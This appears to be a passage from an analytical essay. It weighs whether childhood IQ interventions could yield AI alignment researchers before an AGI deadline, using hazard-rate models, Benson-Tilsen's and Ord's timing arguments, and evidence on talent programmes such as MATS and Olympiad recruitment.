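If the size of the field is held constant, the programme would add fewer researchers with a threshold of 130 than with one of 145. It would lift about 2,370 people over the lower threshold, compared with 217 over the higher one, but a much smaller share of the people able to do the work would actually do it. Suppose the field has 400 American researchers, spread evenly over 20 birth cohorts, so that each cohort supplies 20. The programme reaches a twentieth of the births, which would have supplied one researcher anyway. A 3-point gain would add 0.9 of a researcher with a threshold of 145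 and 0.6 with a threshold of 130.

Replacing the IQ threshold with a gradual relationship gives a similar answer. If a person's chance of becoming an alignment researcher doubles with every 5 IQ points, the average researcher has an IQ of about 131. A 3-point gain then multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(3/5), or about 1.5, and the programme adds half a researcher per cohort. The result therefore depends much more on the size of the field than on the choice of threshold. A tenfold larger field would raise the programme's yield tenfold, provided there were jobs for the extra people.

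It is harder to know whether IQ points gained from a better environment help as much as points a person would have had anyway. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the IQ points people gain from education themselves lead to better life outcomes. Feyrer and colleagues found no effect of iodised salt on how long men stayed in school, which is odd if the salt had raised the IQ of a quarter of them by 15 points. If a gain in IQ doesn't lead people to study longer, it may not lead many of them into research either.

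Programmes can also improve adult outcomes without raising test scores. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study of Boston preschools in which children randomly offered a place went further in education as adults, although their elementary school scores were no higher. Across 29 interventions, Hart and colleagues found an average effect on adult outcomes of about 0.04 standard deviations, and only a weak relationship between a programme's early effect on skills and its later effect on adult outcomes. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. A childhood programme might therefore produce researchers without raising IQ scores, but an effect of this size would not produce many. In the first row of the table, the programme reaches 243 children whose IQs would have been above 145 anyway, and the expected number going into alignment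 is about 0.24. Making these children a tenth more likely to do so would add about 0.02 researchers.

Those same children would also have IQs 3 points higher when they became researchers. If research output rises by 1% per IQ point, as Rieber reports for wages, this improvement is worth less than 0.01 of a researcher. If output doubles with every 10 points, it is worth about 0.06, which increases the 0.2 in the table by a quarter. The improvement would be worth as much as the extra researchers only if output doubled roughly every 3 points, which would mean that a researcher with an IQ of 160 produces about 32 times as much as one with an IQ of 145.

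## What help is worth if it may come too late

A childhood programme can be worth funding even if its researchers will probably arrive too late, provided they would do enough good if they arrived in time. This contradicts the objection's fourth premise. Defenders of slow methods have sound arithmetic, but they assume a plan that solves the whole problem once it is complete. A programme that produces, on average, one researcher for every five birth cohorts is worth far less than such a plan.

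### Benefit times the chance of being in time

In the simplest model, the value of late help is

V = b × (1 − h)^L

where b is the good it would do if it came in time, h is the yearly hazard rate and L is the total lag in years. The second factor is the survival probability at the end of the lag. The table gives it for two lags. Eleven years is the wait for a typical researcher helped at 16, and 25 years is in the middle of the range for a child helped before birth.

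| Yearly hazard rate | Median wait until the deadline | Chance of being in time, 11-year lag | Chance of being in time, 25-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 72% | 47% |
| 5% | 14 years | 57% | 28% |
| 10% | 7 years | 31% | 7% |
| 20% | 3 years | 9% | 0.4% |

At an annual rate of 3%, a prenatal programme loses about half its value to the lag, a smaller loss than many charities accept from ordinary failures. At 20%, it loses almost all of it. The forecasts discussed earlier lie between these rates. A constant rate of about 4% matches Ord's 30% chance that a child helped before birth starts work in time, and a rate of about 8% matches Kokotajlo's 8% chance.

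### Starting a plan sooner

Benson-Tilsen built a more detailed model in 2022, in *The benefit of intervening sooner*. He asked how much risk the world would avoid if people started a plan at time s₁ instead of a later time s₂. An earlier start makes a difference only if AGI arrives between the two dates when the plan would have finished. If the plan takes t years with probability density f(t), and F is the chance that AGI has arrived by a given time, the gain is

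∫ f(t) × [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt

His example is a plan to amplify human intelligence and then use the amplified people to solve alignment. These people have no chance of success for the first 20 years after the method exists, because they are growing up. They must then complete ten research stages in sequence, each taking two years on average but possibly much more or less. The whole plan takes 40 years on average.

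With a constant hazard rate, the integral splits into factors. Let λ = −ln(1 − h), the continuous version of the yearly rate. The chance that a plan started in s years finishes before AGI is

e^(−λs) × e^(−20λ) × (1 / (1 + 2λ))^10

The plan's chance of success is the product of three probabilities, which are the chances that AGI doesn't arrive during the wait before the plan starts, the 20 barren years or the ten stages. At a hazard rate of 5%, λ is 0.0513. The chance of getting through the 20 years is 0.358. Each stage has a 0.907 chance of finishing before AGI, so the chance that all ten do is 0.377. A plan that started today would therefore succeed with probability 0.358 × 0.377 = 0.135. Waiting five years to start multiplies this by 0.774, and waiting ten multiplies it by 0.599. The difference between these two factors is 0.175, and 0.135 × 0.175 is 0.0236, which the post gives as 0.023.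 Starting in five years instead of ten therefore cuts the risk by a little over two percentage points.

| Yearly hazard rate | Success if the plan starts in 5 years | Success if it starts in 10 years | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25.9% | 22.2% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1.06% | 0.63% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.009% | 0.003% | 0.006 |

(The columns are rounded separately.)

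Benson-Tilsen's rule of thumb is that starting n years sooner cuts the risk by n/2 or n/3 percent. That holds when the hazard rate is 3% or 5%, but at 10% the gain is only about n/12 percent. The gain is also small when the rate is very low, because the extra years would rarely make a difference. Starting five years sooner helps most when the rate is about 2%, where it cuts the risk by almost four percentage points.

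He used a simpler version in the *FAQ*. If an intervention means the world is saved in year 40 instead of year 50, it removes the risk that AGI arrives in those ten years. At an annual hazard rate of 5%, the gain is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about five percentage points. At 10%, it is about one point. He thinks even one point is very valuable, which is hard to dispute when the risk is to everyone alive.

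He concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, which is compatible with these figures. In the 2022 model, a plan that starts in five years cannot succeed before year 25, so it only helps if AGI takes longer than that. The chance of AGI within 15 years is 54% at an annual hazard rate of 5%, and 79% at 10%. A person can therefore think the method will probably be useless and still expect it to reduce risk by several percentage points.

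Assuming only 20 years without results is a little optimistic for a childhood programme, since a typical researcher helped before birth starts work 28 years after the programme begins. Replacing 20 with 28 in the formula cuts the gain from 2.4 points to 1.6 at a 5% hazard rate, and from 0.43 to 0.19 at 10%.

### If the yearly risk is not constant

Nobody knows the hazard rate, and this uncertainty raises the chance that a slow plan will be in time. Suppose a funder thinks annual rates of 3% and 20% are equally likely. The chance of being in time after 25 years is 47% at the low rate and 0.4% at the high one, which averages to about 24%. A constant rate of 11.5%, the average of the two, would leave a 5% chance. If 25 years pass without AGI, the low rate was almost certainly the true one. In Benson-Tilsen's model, starting five years sooner would gain this funder 1.8 points, compared with 0.24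 at a known rate of 11.5%.

Economists and biologists know this effect from research on how people value delayed rewards. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, noted that a known, constant risk of losing a reward justifies discounting it by the same proportion each year. People in experiments instead behave as if the risk fell with delay, which makes sense if they are unsure how large the risk is. *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational* draws a similar conclusion about uncertain discount rates and finds that they give the far future much more weight than the usual constant rate does.

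Published AI forecasts have the same shape. Kokotajlo's distribution implies a hazard rate of about 12% a year until 2037 and about 6% from then until 2050. Ord's implied rate reaches about 6% in the mid-2030s and falls to about 2.5% by the early 2050s. A constant rate that fits either forecast for the 2050s will therefore overstate the danger in the following decades, when most of the children would do their work.

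Using the forecasts directly also makes Ord's and Kokotajlo's estimates of the benefit more similar. Under Ord's forecast, a complete solution that arrived in 2050 instead of 2055 would avoid about four percentage points of risk. Under Kokotajlo's, it would avoid two or three. Their medians are eight years apart, but they disagree much less about how likely the deadline is to fall in those five years.

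A funder can make any slow project look worthwhile by giving a little more probability to a very low hazard rate. That extra weight is reasonable only if the funder has some reason to think AGI might take 50 years, such as Benson-Tilsen's doubts that current models have much fluid intelligence.

### If more able people also speed up AI

The 2022 model assumes that the plan has no effect on when AGI arrives. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen lists ways the plan could bring AGI sooner. He does not believe all of them, but says some give him real pause.

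Alignment research and research to make AI more capable use talent differently. Developers of more capable AI have many experiments to run and can soon see which ones work. They can combine good ideas, and many people can work in parallel. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments, and newcomers must understand why earlier approaches failed so that they don't repeat them. More somewhat smart people would therefore speed up AI development but do little for alignment, which benefits mainly from extremely smart people.

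If that is right, it counts against environmental measures more than against strong genetic ones. In the worked example, a 3-point gain for 180,000 children put about 2,370 more people above an IQ of 130 but only 217 more above 145. Suppose ten of the extra people went into AI development for every one who went into alignment. The programme would then reduce the risk only if one alignment researcher could offset ten developers. Even speeding up both fields equally wouldn't help, because if alignment was already going to finish after AI development, it still would, and both would finish sooner.

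These people would have no effect on AI development until about 2050 either, so the lag discounts the harm as heavily as the benefit. It leaves uncertain whether b, the net good they would do if they came in time, is above zero.

A commenter on the post raised a related doubt. They estimated that 6 or 7 million people have an IQ above 145 (revised from about 11 million after another commenter pointed out an error), and said that almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI, giving the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. They concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic judgement, so smarter people might create harder problems without being better at choosing which ones to solve. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking the question through, but guessed that he would continue to see a high value in amplification, and also in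 finding ways to influence other traits. There may be a shortage of able people working on the risk only because few have looked hard at the problem or know how to help, in which case persuasion would do more than childhood nutrition.

The dependence could also work in the other direction. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a credible plan for making people much smarter would weaken the case for building AGI, since the main public justification for AGI is the abundance it would bring. He expects the effect to be fairly small. Iodised salt would have no such effect, because a 4-point gain in IQ won't persuade anyone to stop building AGI.

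### From a complete plan to a few researchers

A more serious problem for the childhood route is that the 2022 model assumes disaster is certain without the plan and that completing the ten stages removes the risk. Benson-Tilsen says both assumptions need correcting. If the chance of disaster without the plan were 30%, and the amplified people had a 50% chance of ever solving alignment, the gain of 2.4 points would shrink to about a third of a point. That would still be a large gain from a five-year head start.

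A programme that produces a few competent researchers adds a little work to an existing field, so its value must be multiplied by the chance that the extra work makes the difference. Cotton-Barratt (2015) offers a way to estimate this chance in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is to within several orders of magnitude, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so each doubling of work adds about the same number of percentage points. The value of one more year of research is therefore proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the deadline.

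Applying this to the worked example requires several assumptions:

- **The yield.** Each birth cohort of 180,000 children produces 0.2 extra researchers, who start at 27 and work for up to 35 years.
- **The time they get.** At a hazard rate of 5%, such a researcher has a 24% chance of starting before the deadline, and averages four years of work before it once the cases with no work at all are included. The cohort as a whole contributes about 0.86 researcher-years. At 10%, it contributes about 0.11.
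- **The size of the field.** An average of 3,000 people work on alignment from 2027 to 2055, which comes to 84,000 researcher-years.
- **The value of more work.** Each doubling of the total raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points.

One extra researcher-year then raises the chance of success by 0.10 / (ln 2 × 84,000), or about 1.7 in a million. A whole birth cohort raises it by about 1.5 in a million at a 5% hazard rate and by about 0.2 in a million at 10%. The five-year head start on a complete plan raised it by about 24,000 in a million at the 5% rate. With 18 researchers per cohort, the most generous estimate in the earlier table, the increase is still only about 120 in a million.

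The field's size and the value of a doubling are guesses. Either could be wrong by a factor of ten, but that would not close a gap of 16,000.

The value of this small contribution also depends on the lag. Cotton-Barratt compared work that helps if AI comes within 20 years with work that helps if it comes in the five decades after that. The median estimate from his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. They thought early AI was only 0.22 times as likely as later AI, but that people could aim their work at it about 1.5 times as well. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that extra work on the early problem is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

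Cotton-Barratt wrote this in 2015, so his early period ends in 2035, and most forecasters now think AI is far more likely to arrive by then than his colleagues did. A child helped before birth can contribute only if AI comes later, when the field will probably be much larger and one more researcher will add less. In his second model, early work attracts more people and so multiplies itself. This makes work on the later problem 50% more valuable than work on the early one, but only for people who can start recruiting now.

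Researchers who arrive late have the advantage of knowing more about which problems matter. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues that people see distant threats poorly and often work on the wrong thing. Ord thought specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Able people are a flexible resource, since someone who grows up in the 2040s can choose a problem that nobody has thought of yet. If this flexibility made the cohort's work ten times as valuable, its contribution would rise to 15 in a million.

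But Ord noted that some research consists of stages that people must complete in order, so extra workers near the end cannot make up for a late start. Benson-Tilsen's ten stages are an extreme case. If alignment research is like that, researchers who arrive five years before the deadline may have time to finish only two or three stages.

The programme would still be good value by ordinary standards. At $10 a child, a cohort costs $1.8 million, so at a 5% hazard rate, reducing risk by one percentage point would cost about $12 billion. One percentage point of risk to 8.2 billion people is 82 million expected deaths, so the programme would cost about $150 per life saved. At a 10% hazard rate, it would cost over $1,000 per life. These estimates assume a lasting gain of 3 IQ points for $10, which no known measure achieves in a rich country. They are also low mainly because the stakes are so high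 that almost any contribution to alignment looks cheap. A donor who accepts those stakes should compare the programme with other ways of reducing the same risk.

### Ord's discount for slow projects

In his essay for Forethought, Ord says he had thought it was too late to write another book about existential risk, because a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. But he gives only about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the worry that it would come too late.

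The discount is much larger at 25 years. If the value of help fell by a fifth every five years, 33% (0.8^5) would remain. The curve fitted earlier to Ord's forecast gives the same figure. On Kokotajlo's forecast, about 10% would remain. A project with a 25-year lag must therefore do three times as much good as an immediate one to be equally attractive on Ord's forecast, and ten times as much on Kokotajlo's.

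Ord defends slow projects by arguing that the best available option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for the deadline. The same reasoning could support a 25-year project, but it would need a much larger lead over the alternatives.

In his examples, such leads come from growth. More than 10,000 people joined Giving What We Can in the 17 years after its launch in 2009. A new field or movement can grow the same way, because its members recruit others. The childhood programme in the worked example adds 0.2 researchers a year however long it runs. Its graduates might found a field or train students, but they could not start until the 2050s.

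Ord also warns of another reason to discount slow work, besides the risk that it comes too late. More people will probably work on AI safety later, so direct work is worth more now, and in some cases this matters more than the risk of missing the deadline. The 33% is therefore probably too high for a researcher who enters the field in the 2050s.

However, in the interview with Robert Wiblin, he rejected blanket advice to choose only projects that produce results within a year or two, and recommended that different people specialise in different time horizons. This allows for some people to work on a 25-year horizon, but it does not show that childhood programmes are the best thing for them to do.

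### Where a given amount of effort does most

Survival probabilities measure how likely each timeline is. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) examines leverage, meaning how much good a given effort would do if a particular timeline turned out to be true. It compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

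People often argue that the earliest scenario has the most leverage, because few people are preparing for it and an AI takeover is more likely. The note adds a consideration that this argument leaves out. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, so

value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

Two researchers separately estimated the second factor, and both found it highest for 2035. Their 2035 estimates were 29% and 54% higher than those for 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a handful of people with nearly all the power. The 2035 estimates were 93% and 58% higher than those for 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. The researchers say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

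They conclude that efforts to prevent a takeover have the most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away. Experienced people who can start immediately should concentrate on the early end of that range. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, which gives them time to build organisations and train people. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as protecting public debate or preventing coups, has the most leverage if AI is more than 10 years away.

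A child helped before birth cannot contribute in any of the three scenarios, because even an early starter would begin work in 2050. The note gives little reason to expect the leverage of alignment work to recover after 2045. On its estimates, a point of takeover risk removed in the 2045 scenario is worth 52% or 63% as much as a point removed in the 2035 one. There would also be less risk left to remove, because governments and other funders would have had longer to act. Even without these children, the effective altruism community would be at least ten times as large in 25 years if it kept growing at its historical rate of 10% to 25% a year.

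Forethought does support slow strategies in general. In the note, it points out that outreach to school and university students is worth much more if AI comes in 2035 or 2045 than if it comes in 2027, and that postponing such work sometimes means losing something. A childhood programme is an extreme case, since nobody in 2040 can improve the prenatal conditions of people born in 2028. But this is a reason to act early only if the programme is worth running at all.

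### Backing the few plans that could succeed outright

Benson-Tilsen would object to adding up small contributions. He argues in the *FAQ* that people in a desperate situation should resist incremental gains that don't raise the chance of overall success, and back the few plans that could succeed, even if each is unlikely to. If AGI is five years away and alignment is very hard, almost nothing will work, so effort should go towards scenarios where there is time for something to work.

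The reasoning is sound within limits. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 90% chance that the deadline falls before 2050, and could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points in that case or by 5 points if the deadline falls later. The expected gain is 0.09 points from preparing for the early deadline and 0.5 points from preparing for the later one, so the donor should prepare for the later one even though it is less likely. One commenter with shorter timelines than Benson-Tilsen's found the argument basically correct, except for people who think they can still do a lot about very short timelines.

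This argument does not support childhood nutrition well. If alignment is too hard for people of present ability, having a few more such people in the 2050s will not solve it. If it is easier than that, today's researchers have a fair chance of solving it, and more of the money should go to scenarios where advanced AI arrives early.

In a narrow case in between, researchers of ordinary talent might be able to solve alignment in 40 years but not in ten. Time would then be the scarce resource, and a steady supply of able young people would help them use it. But the supply would have to be large compared with the field, and the worked example produces one extra researcher every five years.

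Benson-Tilsen's second argument is about neglect. Donors who each believe, correctly, that one cause matters most may all give to it, because none of them checks what the others are doing. He asks whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up intelligence amplification. This argument could justify some money for slow, unpopular research, even from donors who expect AGI soon. It is weaker for iodised salt, because governments and charities already support that for other reasons.

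### Benefits that do not depend on alignment

Those other reasons may be enough to justify improving childhood conditions. By Rieber's figure of about 1% higher wages per IQ point, a lasting gain of 3 points would add about $1,200 a year to a $40,000 salary, and a gain of 4 points would add about $80 a year for a worker in a poor country who earns $2,000. If the link between IQ and wages is causal, a measure that costs $10 a child would repay its cost within the first year of work in either case.

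AI could affect earnings too, because the child will not earn anything for about two decades, and by then transformative AI might have made human wages unimportant or killed everyone. But the discount for this risk matters much less here. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the American worker has a 28% chance of reaching year 25 in a world like the present one, so the expected gain in that year alone is over $300, or 30 times the cost.

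Health benefits are safer still because many come early. Enough iodine prevents goitre as well as impaired development. A child without lead poisoning already learns more easily at seven, whatever happens with AI in 2035. Advocates of genetic methods can make a similar case. Benson-Tilsen claims that strong reprogenetics, if widely adopted, would save at least hundreds of thousands of lives by preventing disease, though he grants that this is a somewhat distant hypothetical.

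A donor who funds a childhood programme for these reasons gets any contribution to alignment at no extra cost. But trying to increase that contribution could be a mistake. The children who gain most from better nutrition and cleaner water are usually the poorest, and very few of them now have a route into alignment research. Moving the programme to well-nourished children near good universities might raise the number of researchers it produces per cohort from 0.03 to 0.2, but it would lose most of the benefit that does not depend on when AGI arrives.

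## Moving able people into alignment work

The objection's last premise is that the same resources would work faster elsewhere. The quickest alternative is talent redirection, which moves people who already have the ability into alignment work. A fellowship of a few months can bring someone into full-time work on AI safety within about a year, for roughly $41,000. Nobody knows how many of those people would have got there anyway, but it would have to be nearly all of them for a childhood programme to produce more additional researchers with the same resources.

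### From a few months to a decade

Experienced machine-learning researchers can move fastest, because they already know how to run experiments and write papers. The field's three main conferences accepted 101 papers on AI safety in 2023 and 370 in 2024. In 2026, two of the three accepted 999 between them. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the counts are rough, and some authors may have relabelled old work. But the number nearly quadrupled in a year, and training new researchers takes too long to explain that growth. Of the 2026 papers with retrievable text, only about one in six had a link to an organisation or funder known for AI safety. Most of the rest presumably came from ordinary researchers who took up the subject.

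MATS runs a 12-week summer fellowship and offered each 2026 fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 worth of computing. Some fellows stay on for an extension. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 of them and reports that within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. Three-quarters had published results, whether as a paper, a forum post or code. These are MATS's own figures, and people who stay for an extension are probably keener than average.

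Mathematicians and physicists often have to learn machine learning first. The formula MATS used to score applicants to its empirical track in 2026 gives some idea of how much their existing skills count. Research skill made up half the score, but MATS multiplied that part by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the work they wanted to do. Mathematics made up only 7%, though mentors in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) care about it more. A year or two of retraining seems a reasonable guess, and a theorist who doesn't need to run experiments might need less.

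A doctoral student who changes topic could have a result in one to three years. The time varies more for undergraduates. One in five MATS fellows has no bachelor's degree yet, but the median fellow is 27, so a typical student of 20 has seven years to go. A 16-year-old recruited through outreach would take six to 11 years, the same as a 16-year-old in a childhood programme, but outreach has the advantage of not having to make the pupil cleverer.

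The table gives these estimates for people approached in 2027. The last two columns use the slow end of each range and the same forecasts as before.

| Route | Time to first useful work | Start at the slow end | Chance of starting in time (Kokotajlo, Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers who change topic | 6–12 months | 2028 | 73%, 95% |
| Fellowships | 6–12 months | 2028 | 73%, 95% |
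| Mathematicians and physicists | 1–2 years | 2029 | 60%, 90% |
| Doctoral students | 1–3 years | 2030 | 50%, 85% |
| Undergraduates | 2–7 years | 2034 | 32%, 65% |
| School pupils aged 16 | 6–11 years | 2038 | 22%, 50% |

For a child helped before birth, the chances were 8% and 30%. Even the slowest kind of redirection does much better.

On very short timelines, only the top few rows matter. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects a shortage of people rather than money, because there will be little time to start projects and train researchers.

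### How big the field is

In 2022, about 400 full-time equivalent staff worked on AI safety, 300 of them on technical research. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and similar work. Only some of the technical researchers work on alignment in the strict sense. If the two counts are comparable, the field grew by about 40% a year. A curve fitted to the number of technical staff since 2010 gives slower growth of 21% a year, which still doubles their number in under four years.

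These counts cover organisations known for AI safety, so they miss many academics and people in companies that don't use the label. They can also be wrong about the organisations they include. The 2025 count gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, but a member of the centre said the number was closer to 18.

Kidd, who runs MATS, estimates that the field is larger, with 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents in 2026. He is probably counting more broadly, so the difference between 1,100 and 4,000 does not measure one year's growth.

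By the lower counts, the field gained more than 200 people a year between 2022 and 2025. The 5% programme in the worked example would add one researcher every five years.

### What the fellowships report

MATS publishes more about its results than most programmes do. In a fundraising post, Kidd reported 446 alumni and more than 120 papers in three and a half years. He said that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety, that 10% have founded an organisation or team, and that each additional fellow costs $40,800.

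In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, 36% of respondents from the latest MATS intake had published something since the programme, compared with 73% of those from the intake before. Many fellows therefore seem to need a few extra months to publish a first result. The 123 respondents were self-selected, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound.

Survey respondents also reported how MATS had helped them. Improved research or technical skill got the most mentions (32), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). A good part of the benefit is therefore that employers can see who is worth hiring. This has some value because it saves them a search, but it doesn't make anyone better at alignment.

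Other programmes make similar claims with less evidence. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, collected their figures in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). LASR Labs says, but only in recruitment posts, that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gives 70% (58 of 83) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term or say how many graduates it counted.

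An outsider looked at more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and also found that about 80% of alumni had stayed in the field. He worked quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. His figure is roughly the same as the one MATS gets, which is only slightly reassuring.

### How many would have come anyway

These figures don't show what effect the programmes had. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. The programmes that discuss their effect rely on asking participants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

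She points to MATS's alumni survey, in which 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. This is awkward because people that keen may well have found another way into the field. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* raises the same suspicion. It reports that about 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before, so rejection evidently doesn't drive everyone off.

A fellow may also take a post that an equally good person would otherwise have taken. In that case, the fellowship changes who does the work without increasing how much gets done. Thomas-Walters found nothing published on this by any of the 17.

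Kidd replied in the comments that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field faster and deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He pointed to a survey in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. He also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. The 78% figure is hard to use because "possibly" could mean almost anything. Hobbhahn's remark is better evidence, though it concerns one organisation and comes from a grateful founder.

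Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap way to test whether programmes move people into AI safety work. Programmes score their applicants, so they could compare people who just made the cut with people who just missed it, and see who was working on AI safety 18 months later. This method, called regression discontinuity, works if the two groups were about equally promising to begin with. They probably were, since MATS (2026), the programme's review of its own selection process, concludes that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate fellows. One test of coding ability predicted who got in but was unrelated to how well they did.

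A commenter who works with another programme, ML4Good, objected that the comparison would miss the people who matter most. A course might admit 15 people mainly for the sake of the best three, who could have more impact than the other 12 combined, and no rejected applicant resembles those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best three were also the most likely to succeed on their own. Both points seem right, so a study of borderline applicants would show whether to admit a few more people but not whether the programme should exist.

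Others in the discussion wanted MATS to go further and admit one intake by lottery. Kidd resisted because he expects AGI within a few years, mentors insist on choosing their own fellows, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants, which would take no mentor's time.

### Mentors, posts and the wrong side of the race

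MATS had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026, so it isn't limited by a shortage of willing people. Kidd says strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Mentors volunteer their time, and he describes them, rather than the fellows, as the programme's main client.

Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, which is at least as many as the low end of Kidd's estimate for the entire field. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. At that ratio, 2,000 fellows would need over 800 mentors even if each mentor took two intakes a year, and the 2025 count found only about 600 technical staff of any seniority. Other programmes must manage with less mentoring, and many of their graduates will not find a post. Employers short of senior staff can only take juniors who need little supervision, so they become very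 selective.

This makes experienced researchers who switch to alignment more valuable than new junior ones, because they need less mentoring and can soon mentor others. A child helped before birth would start as a junior researcher in need of a mentor in 2055, and might be ready to supervise others in the 2060s.

Each new recruit also adds less as the field grows. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, the next recruit to a field of 3,000 people adds only a small fraction of what they would add to a field of 300.

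Some recruits end up making AI more capable. In a 2024 report, MATS found that three of its earlier alumni described themselves as working or interning on capabilities, although one of them gave the job as "alignment and pretraining", so the two kinds of work can overlap. The check of 600 profiles suggested that about 4.5% of alumni worked at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams, compared with 80% in AI safety, a ratio of about one to 18.

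The ratio looks worse if most of the safety researchers would have entered the field anyway. If a fellowship is responsible for only a fifth of the people who go into safety, but for all of those who go into capabilities, it adds fewer than four safety researchers for each person it sends into capabilities. Even alignment research can speed up AI. Companies make their products more useful with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Kidd acknowledges serious disagreement over whether this technique has been good or bad for safety.

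### Whether alignment needs more people or better ones

Benson-Tilsen would say that none of this addresses the real shortage. In the *FAQ*, he compares solving alignment in the next 15 years to asking the Ancient Greeks to reach the moon in 15 years, and he thinks alignment may be harder. He wishes he had spent his years in the field on human intelligence amplification instead. If progress depends on insights that almost nobody can have, the 2,000 fellows of 2026 will produce many papers without making progress on the central problem.

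He may be right about how hard it is, but his analogy is an odd one for someone who wants smarter people. The engineers behind the moon landing were the same kind of human as the Greeks, but there were hundreds of thousands of them, and they had two thousand years of accumulated mathematics and physics to work from. The Greeks lacked time and people at least as much as brilliance.

The evidence from talent programmes also suggests that brilliance is hard to spot in advance. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If the next great insight could come from someone who looks ordinary at 25, admitting more people improves the chance of including that person. That doesn't help if the insight is beyond anyone now alive, which is roughly what Benson-Tilsen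 believes.

His contrast between the 3,000th person in AI safety and the third in human enhancement is a separate, strong argument about neglect. By the logarithmic rule, with headcount standing in for total work, the third person in a field adds 1,000 times as much as the 3,000th if the two fields are equally promising. Even if enhancement had only a 10% chance of arriving in time and a 5% chance of working, the third person's effort would still be worth five times as much as the 3,000th's. The exact figure doesn't deserve much weight, though. The rule is doubtful for a field this small, since three people can't run a laboratory.

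But the argument doesn't extend to schooling and child nutrition, where millions of people already work.

Small IQ gains would also add few researchers if alignment depends on rare insight. Suppose it needs people with an IQ above 160. The programme in the worked example raises the IQ of 180,000 children a year by 3 points each, which on a bell curve puts about seven more of them above 160. If one in 1,000 such people went into alignment, the programme would add one researcher every 137 years. The United States should already have about 8,000 adults above 160, and persuading one in 1,000 of them would add eight researchers now. IQ tests are unreliable at that level, and the bell curve may not hold there, but neither problem is likely to account for such a large difference.

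So a person who accepts Benson-Tilsen's diagnosis should fund strong enhancement, and a person who rejects it should fund recruitment.

### Ability that nobody has used

Some people have shown exceptional ability but never had the chance to use it in research. Recruiters can look for them instead of competing for the same few thousand applicants.

The best-known evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which each country enters up to six school pupils. *Invisible Geniuses* (Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, 2020) traces what contestants from 1981 to 2000 went on to do. Each extra point a contestant scored, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations decades later.

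Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants from richer and poorer countries who had the same score. Those from low-income countries produced about 34% fewer papers and received about 56% fewer citations. They were also less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics, especially at a leading university. Because the two groups had scored equally, differences in money, training and access to good universities explain these gaps better than differences in ability at 17, although some contestants may have preferred medicine or engineering.

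This route is attractive for alignment because the Olympiad has already identified able people and publishes its results. Several thousand people competed between 2008 and 2022, and they are now mostly in their twenties and early thirties. If 1% of 5,000 competitors took up alignment research, that would add 50 people, as many as the childhood programme would add in 250 years. They would need the same retraining as other mathematicians, so the first could contribute by 2029.

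Alignment research differs from contest mathematics, and skill at solving a problem in an afternoon may have little to do with finding the right problem. MATS's offices are in Berkeley and London, so they are of little use to people who can't get a visa. Contests also find only children whose schools entered them. Most of the talented children missed in poor countries have never sat an Olympiad paper, and finding them would take large-scale testing in schools.

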